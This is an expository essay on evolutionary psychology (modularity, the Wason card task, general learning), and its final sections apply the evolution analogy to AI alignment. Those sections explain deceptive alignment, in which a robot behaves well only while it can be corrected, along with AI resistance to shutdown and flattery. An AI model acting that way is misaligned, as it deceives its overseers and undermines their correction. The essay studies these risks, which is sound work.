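Other critics agreed that an inherited circuit cannot find a concept in a fixed place, but argued that it could connect to whichever neurons are active at the right moments. A newly hatched chick, for example, follows the first large moving thing it sees nearby. In nature this is almost always its mother, and the chick soon learns to recognize her in particular. The inherited circuit only has to be roughly right for a few days, after which the learned concept guides the chick instead. As this account predicts, chicks will follow a person if one is there in place of the mother.

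Signals from inside the body could work in the same way. Animals had chemical systems for hunger, fear and sex long before they had a cortex. When a man with a knife makes someone's heart race, the cortex learns to predict the racing heart, and the idea of an armed stranger becomes frightening. A fear of death might develop from associating it with pain, illness and helplessness. This is a plausible way for inherited rewards to shape even abstract values, and Turner agreed that such indirect routes exist. Turner's claim is best understood as ruling out a direct connection to a learned concept, while leaving open how precise an indirect one can be.

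An indirect route still needs a cue that reliably goes along with the concept. Food has taste, babies have faces and cries, and danger can cause pain. Being a descendant has no cue that the senses can detect. An old man might learn from a letter that he has a great-grandchild on another continent. No inherited circuit could recognize that news in writing, whatever the language. If he is delighted, it is because he has learned what the words mean and loves his family, and that love began with people he could see and hear.

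## Specialized modules or general-purpose learning

No one is born knowing who their relatives are, so people have to learn whom to love. Researchers disagree about how the mind does this. Some think it consists of many mechanisms, each specialized for one kind of problem, such as choosing food or recognizing kin. Others think a few general-purpose mechanisms learn to handle whatever problems a person meets. Psychologists call a specialized mechanism a module, and massive modularity is the view that the mind consists mostly or entirely of modules. People can be adaptation-executers even if massive modularity is false, though it may seem otherwise because Tooby and Cosmides are among its best-known defenders.

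### What a module is

The idea that the mind has many different parts goes back to antiquity, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave it its modern form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which lists nine features that modules tend to have. A module typically handles a narrow range of inputs, works automatically, takes half a second or less, and produces fairly simple results. People cannot observe its intermediate steps. It uses fixed brain circuits, develops on a regular schedule, and breaks down in characteristic ways.

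The ninth feature, and the most important to Fodor, is encapsulation, which means that a module cannot use what the rest of the mind knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) reports that adults in some societies, such as hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert, hardly see the illusion at all. Childhood experience therefore seems to shape this part of vision, although an adult's knowledge can't correct the illusion.

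Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that reasoning was not. Someone deciding what to believe may need to use anything they know, since a fact about astronomy can settle a question in archaeology. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber disagreed, and in 1994 he proposed that the mind is modular throughout. *In defense of massive modularity* (Sperber, 2001) describes this proposal as "an extremist thesis."

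To make massive modularity plausible, its defenders dropped most of Fodor's list of module features. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who gave the view its fullest defense in 2006, required only that a module can break down separately from others and that the rest of the mind cannot inspect how it works. Reasoning could be modular in this sense and still draw on much of what a person knows. This weaker definition makes the view easier to believe but harder to test, because Fodor's features were the ones experimenters knew how to look for.

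### Why specialize?

Cosmides and Tooby argue that different problems need different solutions, so a mechanism that handles all of them will handle most of them badly. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into a bush to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. If it heard only a single call for "danger", it would not know which to do.

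Cosmides and Tooby think that what counts as a mistake differs from one problem to the next. If a general learner somehow discovered that sex leads to offspring, it still should not have sex at every opportunity, because inbreeding can harm the offspring. If it then learned to avoid sex with relatives, it should not avoid relatives in general, because helping them spreads its genes. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that the mind needs a specialized mechanism for each incompatible kind of success.

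The argument shows that people need several standards of success, but a single learning mechanism could use them all. Singh and colleagues simulated a learner that had different rewards for different states of hunger and thirst, and used one procedure to learn how to deal with both. The argument therefore supports the claim that evolved motives are varied much more strongly than the claim that learning mechanisms are varied.

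Cosmides and Tooby's other main argument is combinatorial. An animal that makes 100 choices in a day, each between two options, could spend the day in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different ways. A computer assessing a billion of these per second would need about 40 trillion years to assess them all. They argue that a mind without built-in knowledge of what matters would be paralyzed, whereas a specialized mechanism, such as one for finding mates, considers only a few relevant options.

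The philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out in 2005 that a system can have access to all its information without searching all of it. AlphaZero, for example, considered about a thousandth as many chess positions per second as the conventional program it beat, because it had learned which moves were worth considering. Nobody had built that knowledge in, although the program needed millions of games to acquire it. The combinatorial argument shows that a mind must be able to ignore nearly all of its options, but not how much of that ability is inherited. The argument from delayed feedback makes it likely that some of it is inherited.

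Carruthers also argued that complex minds could evolve only out of parts that selection can change separately, because if every part depended on every other, a mutation that improved one part would usually damage the rest. Critics reply that selection often cannot change parts separately. For example, the genes that give an animal two lungs also affect the symmetry of the rest of its body, and the sizes of different brain areas tend to evolve together.

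Better evidence comes from what animals find easy to learn. Rats that feel sick after eating a food will avoid it later, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they do not learn to associate the sickness with a light or a sound. They readily eat an unfamiliar food after smelling it on another rat's mouth, but not after smelling it elsewhere on the rat. Laboratory monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid after watching another monkey react fearfully to one, but seeing a similar reaction to flowers did not make them afraid of flowers.

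These animals are learning, but what they learn depends on inherited expectations about which things go together. The results rule out a learner that treats all associations alike, but are compatible with a single learning mechanism that has some inherited biases. Most critics of massive modularity defend general learning in this weaker sense.

### Four cards and a cheater

The best-known evidence for a module in human reasoning comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Mitchell (1999), in *Can Evolution Explain How the Mind Works?*, describes the original version. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards one must turn over to check the rule that every card with a D has a 3 on its back.

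Only a card with a D on one side and a number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The correct choices are therefore the D, which might have the wrong number on its back, and the 7, which might have a D. Turning over the 3 is pointless because the rule allows other letters with a 3. Most people choose only the D, or the D and the 3.

People are much better at checking whether some rules have been broken than others, even when the logic is identical. Cosmides noticed that the easy rules tended to be social contracts, in which a person may take a benefit only after meeting a requirement. The biologist Robert Trivers had argued in 1971 that exchanging favors can evolve only if individuals can detect those who take favors without returning them. Cosmides therefore proposed that people have a mechanism for detecting cheaters.

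People might have found the easy rules easy only because they had met them before, so Cosmides made up two unfamiliar ones. In the first, islanders regard cassava root as an aphrodisiac and allow only married men, who have a facial tattoo, to eat it. In the second, anthropologists suspect that anyone who eats duiker, a small antelope, has also found an ostrich eggshell, because duikers and ostrich eggshells occur in the same places.

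| Rule | Kind of rule | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| If documents have a D rating, they must have the code 3 | Arbitrary | Under 25% |
| If a person goes to Boston, that person takes the subway | Familiar, factual | 48% |
| If a person is drinking beer, he must be over 21 | Familiar, social contract | Nearly 75% |
| If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo | Unfamiliar, social contract | 75% |
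| If you eat duiker meat, you have found an ostrich eggshell | Unfamiliar, factual | 21% |

Cosmides also tested reversed rules, such as "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." Only a tattooed man who eats no cassava breaks this rule, but a cheater is still a man without a tattoo who eats it. Sixty-seven percent of people chose the cards that would expose a cheater, which was logically the wrong answer. Only 4 percent made the corresponding choice with the reversed duiker rule.

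These are large effects, and familiarity can't explain them. But the two rules differ in more than whether breaking them brings a benefit. The cassava rule states what people must do, and the person solving the puzzle takes it for granted and looks for offenders. The duiker rule is a guess about the facts, and the task is to find out whether it is true. Perhaps people are good at finding violations of any rule about what is allowed. Cosmides and her colleagues responded with experiments that kept a rule about permission but changed the story, for example so that breaking the rule brought no benefit. People then found fewer violations, which is some evidence for a more specific ability.

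In 1995 Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto offered a different explanation based on relevance theory, an account of how people interpret what others say. They argued that people draw whatever conclusions come to mind most easily and stop when these seem informative enough, without analyzing the rule's logic. People immediately conclude from the rule about D and 3 that the D card should have a 3 on its back, so they turn it over. To see why the 7 matters, they have to read the rule as ruling out a D without a 3, and nothing about the cards makes that thought easy or interesting.

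An underage drinker, by contrast, comes to mind at once because the idea is familiar and people care about it. Sperber and colleagues predicted that people would solve the puzzle on any subject if the exception was easy to think of and worth knowing about. For instance, a rule that all the men in a group are married should be easier than the rule about letters, because English has the word "bachelor" for the exception. They confirmed the general prediction in four experiments. Other psychologists later reproduced Cosmides's pattern, including the poorer performance on reversed rules, with stories that had nothing to do with cheating.

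A later critique, *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?*, concludes that the cheater-detection hypothesis "has in fact not yet been tested," because its supporters relied almost entirely on the selection task. Dan Sperber, who co-wrote the critique, strongly supports modules, so this dispute concerns one proposed module and one way of looking for it, rather than massive modularity as a whole.

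The most comprehensive analysis of the puzzle is by Marco Ragni, Ilaria Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird, who combined 228 experiments in 2018. They found that people tend to choose cards that match the rule, cards that could reveal an exception, or both, and that certain contents and instructions make them more likely to look for exceptions. In the theory that fitted best, people first picture examples of the rule and sometimes go on to think of counterexamples. This theory explains performance on the puzzle without a special mechanism for detecting cheating, though the results don't rule out that people have one.

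Other evidence is mixed. A man with brain damage, known as R.M., did much worse on social contracts than on rules about safety, such as wearing a mask around dangerous chemicals, as we would expect if social exchange had its own mechanism. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with this kind of deficit also have other social difficulties. A related claim is that people are especially good at remembering that a particular face belonged to a cheater. The entry *No enhanced recognition memory, but better source memory for faces of cheaters* in FORRT's catalog of replications lists one attempt, from 2025, which failed with a p-value of 0.095. That is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to be strong evidence against the claim. *Can followers detect political leaders who cheat?* (2025) cites experiments with the card puzzle in support of a built-in mechanism for noticing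 dishonest leaders.

### The case for general learning

By 2000 Fodor had become a leading critic of the idea his book had inspired. He argued that a mind made entirely of specialized mechanisms would need something to decide which mechanism should handle each situation. A cheater detector is useful only if something first recognizes that a situation is an exchange. Whatever does this must also examine situations that are not exchanges, so it is less specialized than the detector. If another module does it, something must choose the inputs for that module too.

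The anthropologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 that no separate mechanism has to choose which module handles a piece of information. An enzyme in a cell meets many kinds of molecules and acts only on those that fit it. Modules might similarly all have access to a common pool of information, with each responding only to whatever matched its template. This explains well how information could reach the right module, but it is less helpful about where the matching information comes from. Cassava root doesn't look like a benefit until someone has heard the story about aphrodisiacs, and understanding that story takes knowledge of many different things.

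Samuels made a simpler objection in 1998. The mind could inherit specialized knowledge but reason about it with general-purpose machinery, much as a reader uses a library. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments show at most that people need inherited knowledge about mates, food and kin, which the library model also provides. Most of the evidence for specialized abilities fits both this model and specialized machinery, so the argument for specialized machinery needs further evidence, such as brain damage that removes one ability and leaves similar ones intact.

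The philosophers David Buller and Valerie Hardcastle argued that the brain is too adaptable for genes to have specified many modules in detail. In one demonstration of this adaptability, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The rewired region came to respond to images, and the ferrets could use it to detect lights, although its map of visual features was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

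Defenders of modules answer that a module does not have to be innate, and that particular genes do affect how particular areas of the cortex develop. Both sides can accept that general processes of growth and learning could produce specialized mechanisms. The immune system similarly produces antibodies specialized for a virus that no ancestor ever met, through a process that selection built.

### Mechanisms from culture

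The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks many of the most distinctively human mechanisms develop in this way. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that people acquire imitation, language and the ability to understand other people's thoughts largely through culture, from those around them. She uses reading as her model. People invented writing little more than 5,000 years ago, and most could not read until recently, so selection cannot have built a mechanism for reading. Yet people who learn to read develop a brain region that specializes in written words, in nearly the same place in everyone.

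On Heyes's account, genes contribute more general advantages, such as a tolerant temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and more powerful learning and memory. For imitation, she supports this with an experiment she published with Caroline Catmur and Vincent Walsh in 2007. When people watch someone move a finger, the muscles of the same finger in their own hand become slightly more active. After people practiced moving their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and vice versa, the effect reversed. If a short period of training can reverse the link between seeing and doing, ordinary experience, such as watching one's own hands, may have created it. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first weeks and found no evidence that they imitated adults, contrary to earlier reports.

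Language is harder to explain this way. Deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s created a sign language that no adult had taught them, so they cannot have acquired it from their culture. But its grammar became richer as younger children joined, which suggests that learning from others also mattered a great deal.

Studies of animal intelligence also suggest a general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and so do members of some other species. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks that relied on different senses and motives. Mice that were good at one task tended to be good at the rest, and a single factor accounted for 38 percent of the variation. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues found a similar pattern across 62 primate species, using reports of tool use, innovation, deception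 and other behaviors. Species that did more of one tended to do more of the others.

Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such studies in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They judged the results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted further tests of whether the common factor reflects it. The factor could also arise because modules share parts, or because an animal with better memory or faster nerves would do better on every task, however many modules it used. They concluded that the best current model is a mixture, in which some modules develop automatically with fixed content and others form when an animal learns a skill so thoroughly that it becomes automatic.

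### What language models add

In 1994 Cosmides and Tooby wrote that the problems people solved in the Pleistocene "would defeat any modern artificial intelligence system," and that it was hard to imagine a domain-general system solving any of them. They had earlier cited engineers' failure to build machines that came close to human language as a sign of how specialized the human ability must be. Large language models have since learned to converse, translate and write computer programs, mostly by training on a single general task, predicting the next piece of text. The failure of general-purpose systems is therefore no longer evidence for modules.

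The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that large language models refute the linguist Noam Chomsky's view that children need inborn knowledge of grammar. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull had argued in the *New York Times* that year that such programs learn languages no human could acquire as easily as those humans can, and so tell us little about people. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim with small language models. The models had more difficulty learning artificial languages with unnatural word orders or rules than learning English, at least in the clearest cases. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has concluded more broadly that the success of such networks supports the view that the mind relies on general faculties, such as memory and attention, rather than on many modules with inborn content.

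Language models are better evidence of what general-purpose learning can achieve than of how children learn. They train on trillions of words, and a child who heard ten million words a year would take 100,000 years to hear a trillion. The gap was smaller in the 2023 BabyLM competition, where researchers trained models on no more than 100 million words and the best did well on tests of English grammar. But even these models learn from text that people wrote, so if human minds contain specialized modules, some of the information in those modules is in the text.

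In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that a large language model, like people, solved Wason's card puzzle more often with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. No one had built a cheater-detection module into the model, so learning can make reasoning depend on content in a similar way. But the model may have picked up this effect from people who already had it.

Language models can also develop specialized parts that nobody designed. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues reported in 2024 that each of 18 models had a small set of units that responded much more to sentences than to lists of nonwords. Disabling these units damaged the models' language far more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen units. The fact that part of an adult brain is specialized is therefore not by itself evidence that it evolved for that purpose.

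This bears mainly on whether a general learner can acquire knowledge. It does not affect Cosmides and Tooby's claim about standards of success, because engineers give a language model its standard, while an animal has to inherit one.

### A dispute about a word?

Some researchers think the two sides have mostly misunderstood each other. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) argued that critics kept attacking Fodor's kind of module, which evolutionary psychologists had never meant. Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its function. A mechanism for judging how many objects there are is a module because it does that job, and it needs inputs that have already been separated into objects. Whether it is fast, automatic or encapsulated depends on the job. On this definition, most of the mind is obviously modular, and Barrett and Kurzban say it is more useful to ask how a system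 works than whether it is modular.

Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, go further and recommend dropping the word "modularity." They think Fodor described the mind from the point of view of a person who finds some processes out of reach, while evolutionary psychologists describe it as a set of mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. The second description includes no separate person for a mechanism to be isolated from, and thinking hard about a new problem is also something that mechanisms do. It also doesn't make sense to count mechanisms. The digestive system, the intestine within it and the tiny projections that line the intestine each have a function, and any of these could count as one mechanism.

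The proposal clears up a good deal of confusion, particularly the assumption that evolved mechanisms must be rigid and unconscious, but it doesn't settle everything. The philosopher Jonathan Egeland objected in 2024 that most defenders of massive modularity claim more than that mechanisms have functions. They also claim that each one handles a restricted subject, or domain, which critics can reasonably deny. Domains are hard to define, though. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* observes that psychologists tend to give examples of them and rarely offer a principled definition. If "social life" counts as one domain, a mechanism specialized for it could still be very general.

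### Executing adaptations without modules

The claim that organisms are adaptation-executers does not depend on how this dispute turns out. It requires only that organisms run inherited mechanisms, and a general-purpose learning mechanism can be one of them. As Pietraszewski and Wertz point out, learning mechanisms are also products of selection and respond to features of the world that were reliable in the past.

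A mind at the opposite extreme from massive modularity would have one learning procedure and a few inherited rewards, such as sweetness, warmth and company. It would not know at birth how to get any of them. Over its life it would learn whatever actions led to them, and it could learn actions that no ancestor ever performed. But learning would not replace these rewards with the goal of spreading genes. In every environment, the mind would execute the same adaptation, which is to do more of whatever has led to those rewards. If sweetness no longer came with energy, it would still seek sweetness.

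Defenders of modules have moved toward a similar view. Elsa Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby accepted in 2007 that the mind presumably contains some general-purpose programs, but argued that these guide behavior well only when combined with specialized ones. In the imagined mind, the only specialized part is the set of rewards. Real people surely inherit more, including the cues by which they recognize siblings.

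A general learner would become a fitness-maximizer if its reward were fitness itself, but animals can't sense fitness, so selection could not have built such a reward. Generality makes an animal better at reaching its goals, whatever they are. The Darwinian anthropologists were right that people are flexible, but flexibility alone does not make them pursue fitness.

If Heyes is right, the view of organisms as adaptation-executers needs a qualification, because people execute a mixture of adaptations and cultural inventions. A mechanism people acquire through culture, such as the ability to read, is not an adaptation in the sense used here, since it does not exist as a result of spreading genes. Cultural inventions can be much more up to date than adaptations, but they spread because people copy them, whether or not that helps anyone's fitness. Having small families may have spread this way.

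### Two kinds of error

The two kinds of mind would make different mistakes. Consider three hypothetical animals whose ancestors lived on sweet red fruit. One inherits a rule to eat whatever is round and red. Another inherits a liking for sweetness and learns how to get it. The third is a fitness-maximizer that somehow knows how each food will affect its fitness.

| New condition | Eats what is round and red | Learns what leads to sweetness | Maximizes fitness |
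|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe fruit is now green | Goes hungry | Tries green fruit and keeps eating it | Eats green fruit |
| Red beads lie on the ground | Swallows the beads | Tries one and then ignores them | Ignores them |
| Packets of worthless sweetener appear | Ignores the packets and eats fruit | Learns to find and open packets | Ignores the packets and eats fruit |

An organism that learns from reward copes far better than one that follows a fixed rule when its environment changes in ways it can taste. It does worse when something new provides the reward without the benefit, because the organism will work to get more of it.

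The yellow sodium lamps that used to light most parking lots cause errors in a specialized mechanism, human color vision. It corrects for changes in natural light, so a red car looks red at noon and at dusk, but Tooby and Cosmides note that the correction fails under these lamps. Everyone with normal vision makes the same mistake, even people who know about it, and it affects only the perception of color. Male jewel beetles that try to mate with beer bottles make a similarly limited mistake, because they cannot learn more elaborate behavior such as collecting the bottles.

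A learner can make very elaborate errors. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to receive a small electric current in certain parts of the brain. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day, their only chance to eat, to choose between a lever for this stimulation and a lever for food. Some chose the stimulation and starved. The rats had learned a new skill well, but for a reward that no longer signaled anything useful. Their ancestors never encountered levers, so the error was not a misfiring of a specialized response to levers.

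Greater intelligence makes fixed errors less important, because a clever animal can work around them, but it can make a learner's errors worse. A person who likes sweetness can plant sugar cane, build a refinery and open a shop, which a simpler animal with the same liking could not do. A learner's errors also vary more between individuals, because they depend on what each has discovered. Some of the Efe walked nine hours to get tobacco, which someone who had never tried it would not do.

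A learner can correct some errors within its own life, but only those whose effects it can feel. If the sweetener also caused stomach pain, the animal would soon stop eating it, because it inherited an aversion to pain along with its liking for sweetness. It would never correct an error whose only effect was to leave it with fewer descendants. A fixed rule can change only through selection, as seems to have happened in the moths that became less attracted to lamps.

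Most human cases combine specialized mechanisms with general-purpose learning. People who have lived for years with an adopted sibling respond to that cue of kinship even when they know they are not related, much as a car's color can look wrong under a lamp to someone who knows its real color. Contraception depends more on learning, like the rats' lever-pressing. No one inherits a response to contraceptive pills. Chemists worked out how to make them, and people learned to use them because they wanted sex without having a baby for the time being.

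## The argument from human evolution to the goals of AI

When people learned to make contraceptives and sweeteners, they used the knowledge to get what they already wanted, regardless of the effect on their fitness. Some AI researchers expect that capable AI systems will likewise pursue the goals they already have, regardless of whether this serves the purpose of their training.

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior by hand. They start with an artificial neural network whose weights are random numbers, so its output is nonsense. They give it a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, and score its performance with a formula called the training objective. A procedure called gradient descent calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have improved the score, and moves each weight slightly in the better direction. After an enormous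 number of these steps, the network does the task well. Companies then train chatbots further, with scores that depend on whether people approve of the answers or the answers pass automatic checks.

The training objective determines how the weights change, but nobody installs it in the network as a goal. Any mechanism inside the network that produces high-scoring behavior can persist through training. If a system comes to plan toward a goal, that goal could be a high score, the task the engineers intended, or something else that correlated with both during training.

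### From taste buds to trained networks

Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on adaptation-executers was about people and tools, and made no prediction about AI. He argued that a screwdriver's purpose exists in its designer's mind and isn't represented in the screwdriver, so a Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape when someone uses it on a flat-head screw. Taste buds had no designer, and exist because many generations of ancestors who liked sugar ate fruit and had children.

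Yudkowsky concluded that nobody who deliberately aimed to maximize inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since one cookie has no measurable effect on anyone's number of descendants. *Thou Art Godshatter*, from the same year, uses the better example that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it could lead to a birth.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible actions or plans for ones that score high by a standard represented inside it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, although the person who designed it was. Plants respond in ways that selection fixed in advance, while people also search for ways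 to reach their goals. In these terms, natural selection is roughly an optimizer that produced another optimizer, the human brain, which has different goals. The paper suggests the decision not to have children as a possible example of this difference.

They worry that gradient descent could do the same. They express the relationship between the two optimizers as

θ* = the θ that maximizes E[B(π(θ))], where π(θ) = the π that maximizes E[M(π | θ)]

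A neural network with a given set of weights behaves in whatever way best serves its own goal, and training selects the weights whose behavior scores best on the training objective. The goal affects the score only through behavior, so two systems with different goals that behave alike in training will score the same.

Suppose a system gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where the doors are the only red things. A system with the goal of reaching doors and one with the goal of reaching red things would do equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects elsewhere, the second system would navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making a system's goals match its training objective. They distinguish it from outer alignment, the problem of choosing an objective that expresses what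 the programmers want.

They call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. Most of their case rests on separate arguments about training.

### Why training might favor proxies

One of these arguments explains why training might produce a system that searches for good actions, rather than one that runs fixed responses. In their toy model, training settles on

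x* = the x that maximizes (P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total effort available for training, and N is the number of different situations, each of which needs its own behavior. The system does an amount x of searching in each situation, and f(x) is the training effort needed to build that ability. Training must divide the remaining effort, P − f(x), among all N situations, whereas the system can apply all its searching to the one it is in.

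Suppose that P is 1,000, each unit of x uses 50 units of effort, and x cannot exceed 10. With 10 situations, fixed responses alone give each situation 100 units of effort, while building the full ability to search gives each 60. With 1,000 situations, fixed responses alone give each 1 unit, while building the full ability to search gives each 10.5. Building an optimizer therefore has a greater advantage in more varied environments.

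An optimizer may find a proxy easier to pursue than the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, this child would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need to work this out, because selection has in effect already done the calculation. Gradient descent could save a system computation in the same way. Limits on a system's computation time would therefore make learned optimizers less likely to arise, but would make those that did arise more likely to pursue proxies.

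Training may also fail to distinguish between goals even when the data are enough to tell them apart. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A system whose goal is button presses and one whose goal is light will both press as often as they can. An observer could tell from the delay that the reward is for the light, but both systems earn the same reward, so training does not favor the one whose goal is light.

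Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason for proxies that applies more to evolution than to AI. Early humans could not have learned about genes from experience, so the genome would have had to encode a model of DNA for them to want to spread their genes. Gradient descent, however, adjusts an AI system's weights directly, and the system's training data may contain a good deal of information about its objective.

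However, a system that learns what its objective is might not adopt it as a goal. A robot might want to reach corner B of a room when its training objective is to reach corner A. Suppose it will run five times, and engineers will correct it only during the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A twice, they will leave its goal alone, and it can go to B three times. A robot that understood this would behave perfectly during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, and think a system might discover its situation by studying the world, as people discovered evolution. They wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

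### Skills that carry over better than goals

In 2022 Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its good behavior will. At the time he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and that had supported the 2019 paper. His central analogy is again human evolution. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. They could not have understood how either helped spread their genes, so they could not have done it for that reason. People can understand this, but they still eat and have sex for the old reasons, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

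Soares explains the difference by comparing good reasoning to a well that systems tend to slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, just as everyone who learns arithmetic correctly gets the same answers. Good reasoners can still have different goals, so nothing comparable pulls a system toward the goals its makers intended. Better reasoning may even undo earlier training, because a system can pursue almost any goal more successfully if nobody switches it off.

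Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems learn to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. Then one system becomes capable far beyond anything in its training, a change Soares calls the sharp left turn. It keeps its skills but starts trying to stop people from shutting it down.

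Soares grants that engineers have a better chance than natural selection did, because they can foresee the problem and change the training. But he thinks correct answers to moral questions are little evidence either way, and he expects people who doubt him now to go on doubting until it is too late. He admits that this makes the claim hard to test in advance. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say exactly which ones.

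Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that the break might also come late. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes a passage in which he observes that people did not abandon fitness when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year takeoff. The break came with a later burst of technology that included contraception. If AI follows the same pattern, a long record of good behavior is weak evidence about how a much more capable system will behave.

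### Offers that a fitness-maximizer would accept

Later in 2022, Soares responded to people who doubted that humans fail to maximize fitness. The birth-rate evidence already shows this failure, but he proposed some more direct tests of what people value.

Soares imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that better performs its functions, such as leading you to settle in safe places with plenty of food. If losing the enjoyment would make you less attractive to partners, the offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. A fitness-maximizer would accept, but Soares thinks most people would refuse. He also asks parents whether almost everything valuable about their children would be lost if the children came to run on silicon and no longer had genomes.

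Soares's most extreme offer is to kill you now and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness-maximizer would consider this one of the best offers it could get. Most people would be horrified, though they might refuse simply because they don't want to die. Soares tries to rule this out by saying that he would happily accept a replacement that pursued his own deepest values. But he partly expects that such a replacement would soon bring him back, so his answer does not completely separate not wanting to die from not caring about spreading one's genes. The question about silicon is a cleaner test, because the children survive and only their genes disappear.

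Yudkowsky and Soares later put a milder offer to readers online, and describe the results in an online supplement to their 2025 book. For one dollar, a shady superbeing will arrange for a million children born next year to carry one of your chromosomes each. The parents have agreed, and the children will never know you. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, about 49 percent refused. At a price of $10,000, only 30 percent accepted. (Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer to having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the right figure is about 43,500.)

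They advise against taking the poll too seriously. The respondents were Yudkowsky's Twitter followers, some may have distrusted the superbeing, and some who accepted may have thought their genes would benefit the children. Even so, if people cared about their genes as much as they care about their own children, far more would have paid the dollar.

Soares also distinguished two claims that people tend to conflate. The first, which he hoped was uncontroversial, is that humans do not maximize fitness. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only the way humans care about fitness. Someone might reply that people love their children, which is close to caring about fitness, so an AI that came equally close to caring about goodness would do quite well.

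Soares answers that two similar goals can have very different best outcomes. Parents would still love children who gave up their genomes, so once technology allowed this, love would no longer promote fitness at all. An AI might likewise satisfy its own version of goodness in ways that contained nothing we would call good. He thought this second claim was clear but less obvious than the first, and people can accept the first without accepting the second.

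### Ice cream and sucralose

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Its fourth chapter, on what AIs will want, is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For," according to the book's online resources.

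*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* is the economist Robin Hanson's critical review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarizes the book as arguing that someone who knew only how selection had shaped humans could hardly have predicted that they would like ice cream, the calorie-free sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could find a substitute for obedience, much as people found one for sugar. They imagine it "inventing its own sucralose version of subservience" once it has the power. It might find a way to get more of whatever it found rewarding about serving people, without any people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what helped them became a large one when technology improved.

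*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the online supplement, uses squirrels to explain why such differences arise. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to spread its genes would need to understand winter, hunger, mating and how they are connected. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have understood any of this, and natural selection could produce a simple urge to hide nuts much more easily. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also builds in whatever most easily improves behavior right away. They suspect that chatbots flatter people because training gave them something like an urge to flatter.

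Many different urges could produce the same good behavior in training. An AI that reliably paints a barn red might like bright colors, smooth arm movements, its owner's approval or, more likely, some mixture of these. The difference would hardly matter until the AI became more intelligent or could change its surroundings.

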